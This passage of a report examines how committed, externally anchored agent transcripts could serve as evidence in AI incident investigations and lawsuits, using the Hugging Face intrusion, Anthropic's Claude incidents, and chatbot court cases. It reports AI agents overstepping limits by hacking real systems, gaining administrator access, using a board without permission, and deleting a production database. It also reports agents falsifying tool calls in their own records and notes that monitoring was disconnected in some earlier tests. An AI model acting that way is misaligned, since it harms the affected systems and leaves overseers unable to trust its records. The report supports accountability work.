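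These guarantees assume that the audited system can be rerun exactly, that nobody steals a signing key and that the parties influence one another only through recorded messages. Commercial language models often can't be rerun exactly, in which case replays provide only statistical evidence. The experiments used simulated incidents, some based on reports of real robot accidents.

The verdict depends heavily on which duties the parties registered. When Du and Chen changed only the duties, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. In the deleted-database example, node 5 proves a breach only if some party had a duty to get approval before deleting data. The parties should therefore agree on these duties, and commit to them, before the agent starts work.

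### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to OpenAI for a total of six days. They received free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, but no payment. OpenAI supplied their main records:

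| Record | How OpenAI selected it | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70,000 messages and files from a board the agents used without permission | Copied the board's contents on 20 July | Agents also communicated elsewhere and may have edited entries |
| About 285 transcripts | Searched for signs of the intrusion | Omitted many agents that had used the board |
| 1,196 transcripts, overlapping with the first set | Searched for references to the board | Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity |

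The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that some of its judgment calls reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

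To check coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can support such a claim, because if investigators traced every message in it, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all messages came from agents with no transcript in the set. However, both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, so this check could not detect activity missing from both.

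The investigators were less certain that the records were intact. OpenAI told them that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they saw no evidence that it had. But over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious cases, but they could not rule out successful tampering elsewhere. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator access to a system hosting the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it.

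The amount of text also limited the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, although another version of the model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. Commitments would not have helped with this, because a reader can misunderstand an unaltered transcript.

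If OpenAI had committed to each step as it happened and anchored the roots outside its own systems, the investigators could have settled four points:

- They could have checked whether anyone had altered the transcripts between the attack and their first visit on 29 July.
- Frequent anchors of the message board would have revealed edits to messages that the anchors already covered.
- A published count of nodes for each run would have shown how many recorded steps were missing from its transcript.
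- A tree covering all the runs would have let them test OpenAI's search. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 300 randomly chosen runs from outside the selected set contained no reference to the board, the investigators could have been 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those runs did.

Anchors would also have helped with dates. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to estimate when each action took place. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for just 20 tool calls.

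Commitments would not have corrected the falsified tool calls or recovered the agents' unrecorded messages. Brömme notes in discussing this incident that commitments protect only records captured and anchored before the tampering.

### Anthropic's revised account

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, it found another set with internet access that this search had missed. One transcript in that set recorded a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

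If Anthropic had anchored its transcripts, outsiders could verify that the January transcript had not changed since then. The anchor would also show that Anthropic already had this transcript when it reported only three incidents in July, but not whether anyone had read it. A tree that marked tests with internet access would have mislabeled these tests, because Anthropic did not know they had it.

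Random openings would probably not have found the incidents either. The incidents involved seven test runs, so an auditor who opened a million of the 481 million transcripts at random would have had about a 1.4% chance of finding even one. To find events this rare, investigators have to search the transcripts' contents, and Anthropic would have to give them access.

The more important correction concerned what the models believed. In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets, apparently because they thought they were in a simulation, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly dismissed evidence that its surroundings were real.

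Anthropic tested Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation by restarting it from points in the transcript and editing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A commitment to the original reasoning would have preserved every statement about a simulation, but it would not have shown that the first explanation was wrong.

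Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript. An earlier anchor would let readers confirm that the published transcript matched the original. Anthropic has also given METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and allowed employees to share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. METR's access is more useful than an anchor for finding incidents that Anthropic missed.

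### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first legal steps after the Hugging Face attack used existing powers. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to ask OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including internal reviews, records of earlier intrusions and staff concerns about safeguards. They warned that failing to do so could lead to sanctions for destroying evidence. Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena demanding that OpenAI respond to the state's investigation (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

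California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested its technology without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. California wants a court to order changes at the company, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

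The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the suit targets something "every major AI lab" faces.

Anchored records could help establish when OpenAI had evidence of earlier incidents. If a monitoring system logged a warning in June, an anchor from that day would prevent OpenAI from secretly deleting the warning or claiming it came later. The court would still need emails and testimony to learn whether anyone had read it.

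Regular anchors could also show when monitoring stopped. The attorneys general cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. If each monitor had published roots on a fixed schedule, as CloudTrail does with its digest files, a disconnection would have left a visible gap. Outsiders could not tell from the gap alone whether the cause was a fault, maintenance or a decision to continue without monitoring.

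The central questions in the suit are what counts as an incident, whether the attack was foreseeable and whether the safeguards were adequate. Commitments would not settle these questions, because the parties could disagree about them even if they agreed on every record.

### Chat records as evidence

Courts already deal with chatbot conversations that nobody can authenticate cryptographically. Xing and colleagues discuss three cases. In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, an arson case, an affidavit used the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of his intent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, families argued that chatbots had contributed to the deaths of their teenage sons, and submitted conversations as evidence. In all three, confidence in the records depended on seized devices, the platform's logs or admissions by the parties.

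An earlier commitment signed by the platform would show that a conversation had not changed since the signature. In the Rinderknecht case, that could rule out later editing of the questions, but it would not show who typed them or what the person intended. In the cases brought by families, it could settle what the chatbot wrote, leaving open whether the product was defective or caused the death.

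The Raine case also shows that people can dispute a conversation without alleging that anyone altered it. In its November 2025 response, OpenAI argued that the family's complaint quoted selected passages that needed more context, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. With a root covering the whole account and a count of the messages, the court could see how much each side had left out, but the judge would still have to decide which omitted messages mattered.

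A commitment can make a misleading selection more convincing. When someone shares part of a conversation in Xing and colleagues' system, the software builds a new hash chain from the chosen exchanges, and the user and the server both sign it. The recipient can then verify that the platform has not altered those exchanges. The signatures confirm only the extract's wording, but they could make it look like a fair account of the conversation.

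### Are ordinary evidence rules enough?

A sceptic could argue that courts handled disputed records long before Merkle trees existed. US law requires parties to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Courts can order a company to produce its logs and, if it disobeys, treat disputed facts as proved. Falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Experts can also copy a company's disks and question the engineers who ran the system.

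The companies often do not dispute the basic record either. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze. Bindschaedler and colleagues cite this case as motivation for their recorder. The customer described the deletion publicly and Replit's chief executive acknowledged it, so a commitment would have added little to that admission.

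In the Hugging Face case, the most useful outside record came from the victim. According to the Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In its technical report, Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Unlike a commitment, this record could reveal actions that OpenAI's own logs had missed.

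These arguments show that commitments cannot replace legal powers or independent witnesses. But legal penalties deter tampering only if someone can detect it, and a developer who edits its own database may leave little evidence. A commitment makes the edit detectable even if no whistleblower comes forward and the developer makes no mistake.

The ordinary rules are also limited by timing. The attorneys general sent their letter three weeks after the main period of the attack. OpenAI may already have had a legal duty to preserve evidence, but nobody outside the company could check whether it had done so during those weeks. Forensic copies have the same weakness. US federal evidence rules allow an expert to authenticate a copy by comparing its hash with the original's, but this only shows that the copy matches what was on the disk when the copy was made. An anchor made during the agent's run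 covers the period before the expert arrives.

Courts also have rules against selective quotation. If one party presents part of a statement, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the other party introduce any other part that fairness requires. The other party can use this rule only if it knows that more text exists. If a trace is committed and its number of nodes is published, that party can work out how many nodes remain closed and use the links to help decide which ones to request. An auditor can further reduce the risk of selective opening by reporting refusals and closed nodes next to the openings that passed.

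The benefit of a commitment therefore depends on who else recorded the same step. For node 6, the hosting provider probably has its own record of the delete command, and a subpoena for that record may be enough. Node 4 exists only in systems that the developer or its model supplier controls. Without an early anchor, a court trying to determine whether the developer rewrote the reasoning after the accident may have little but the developer's word.
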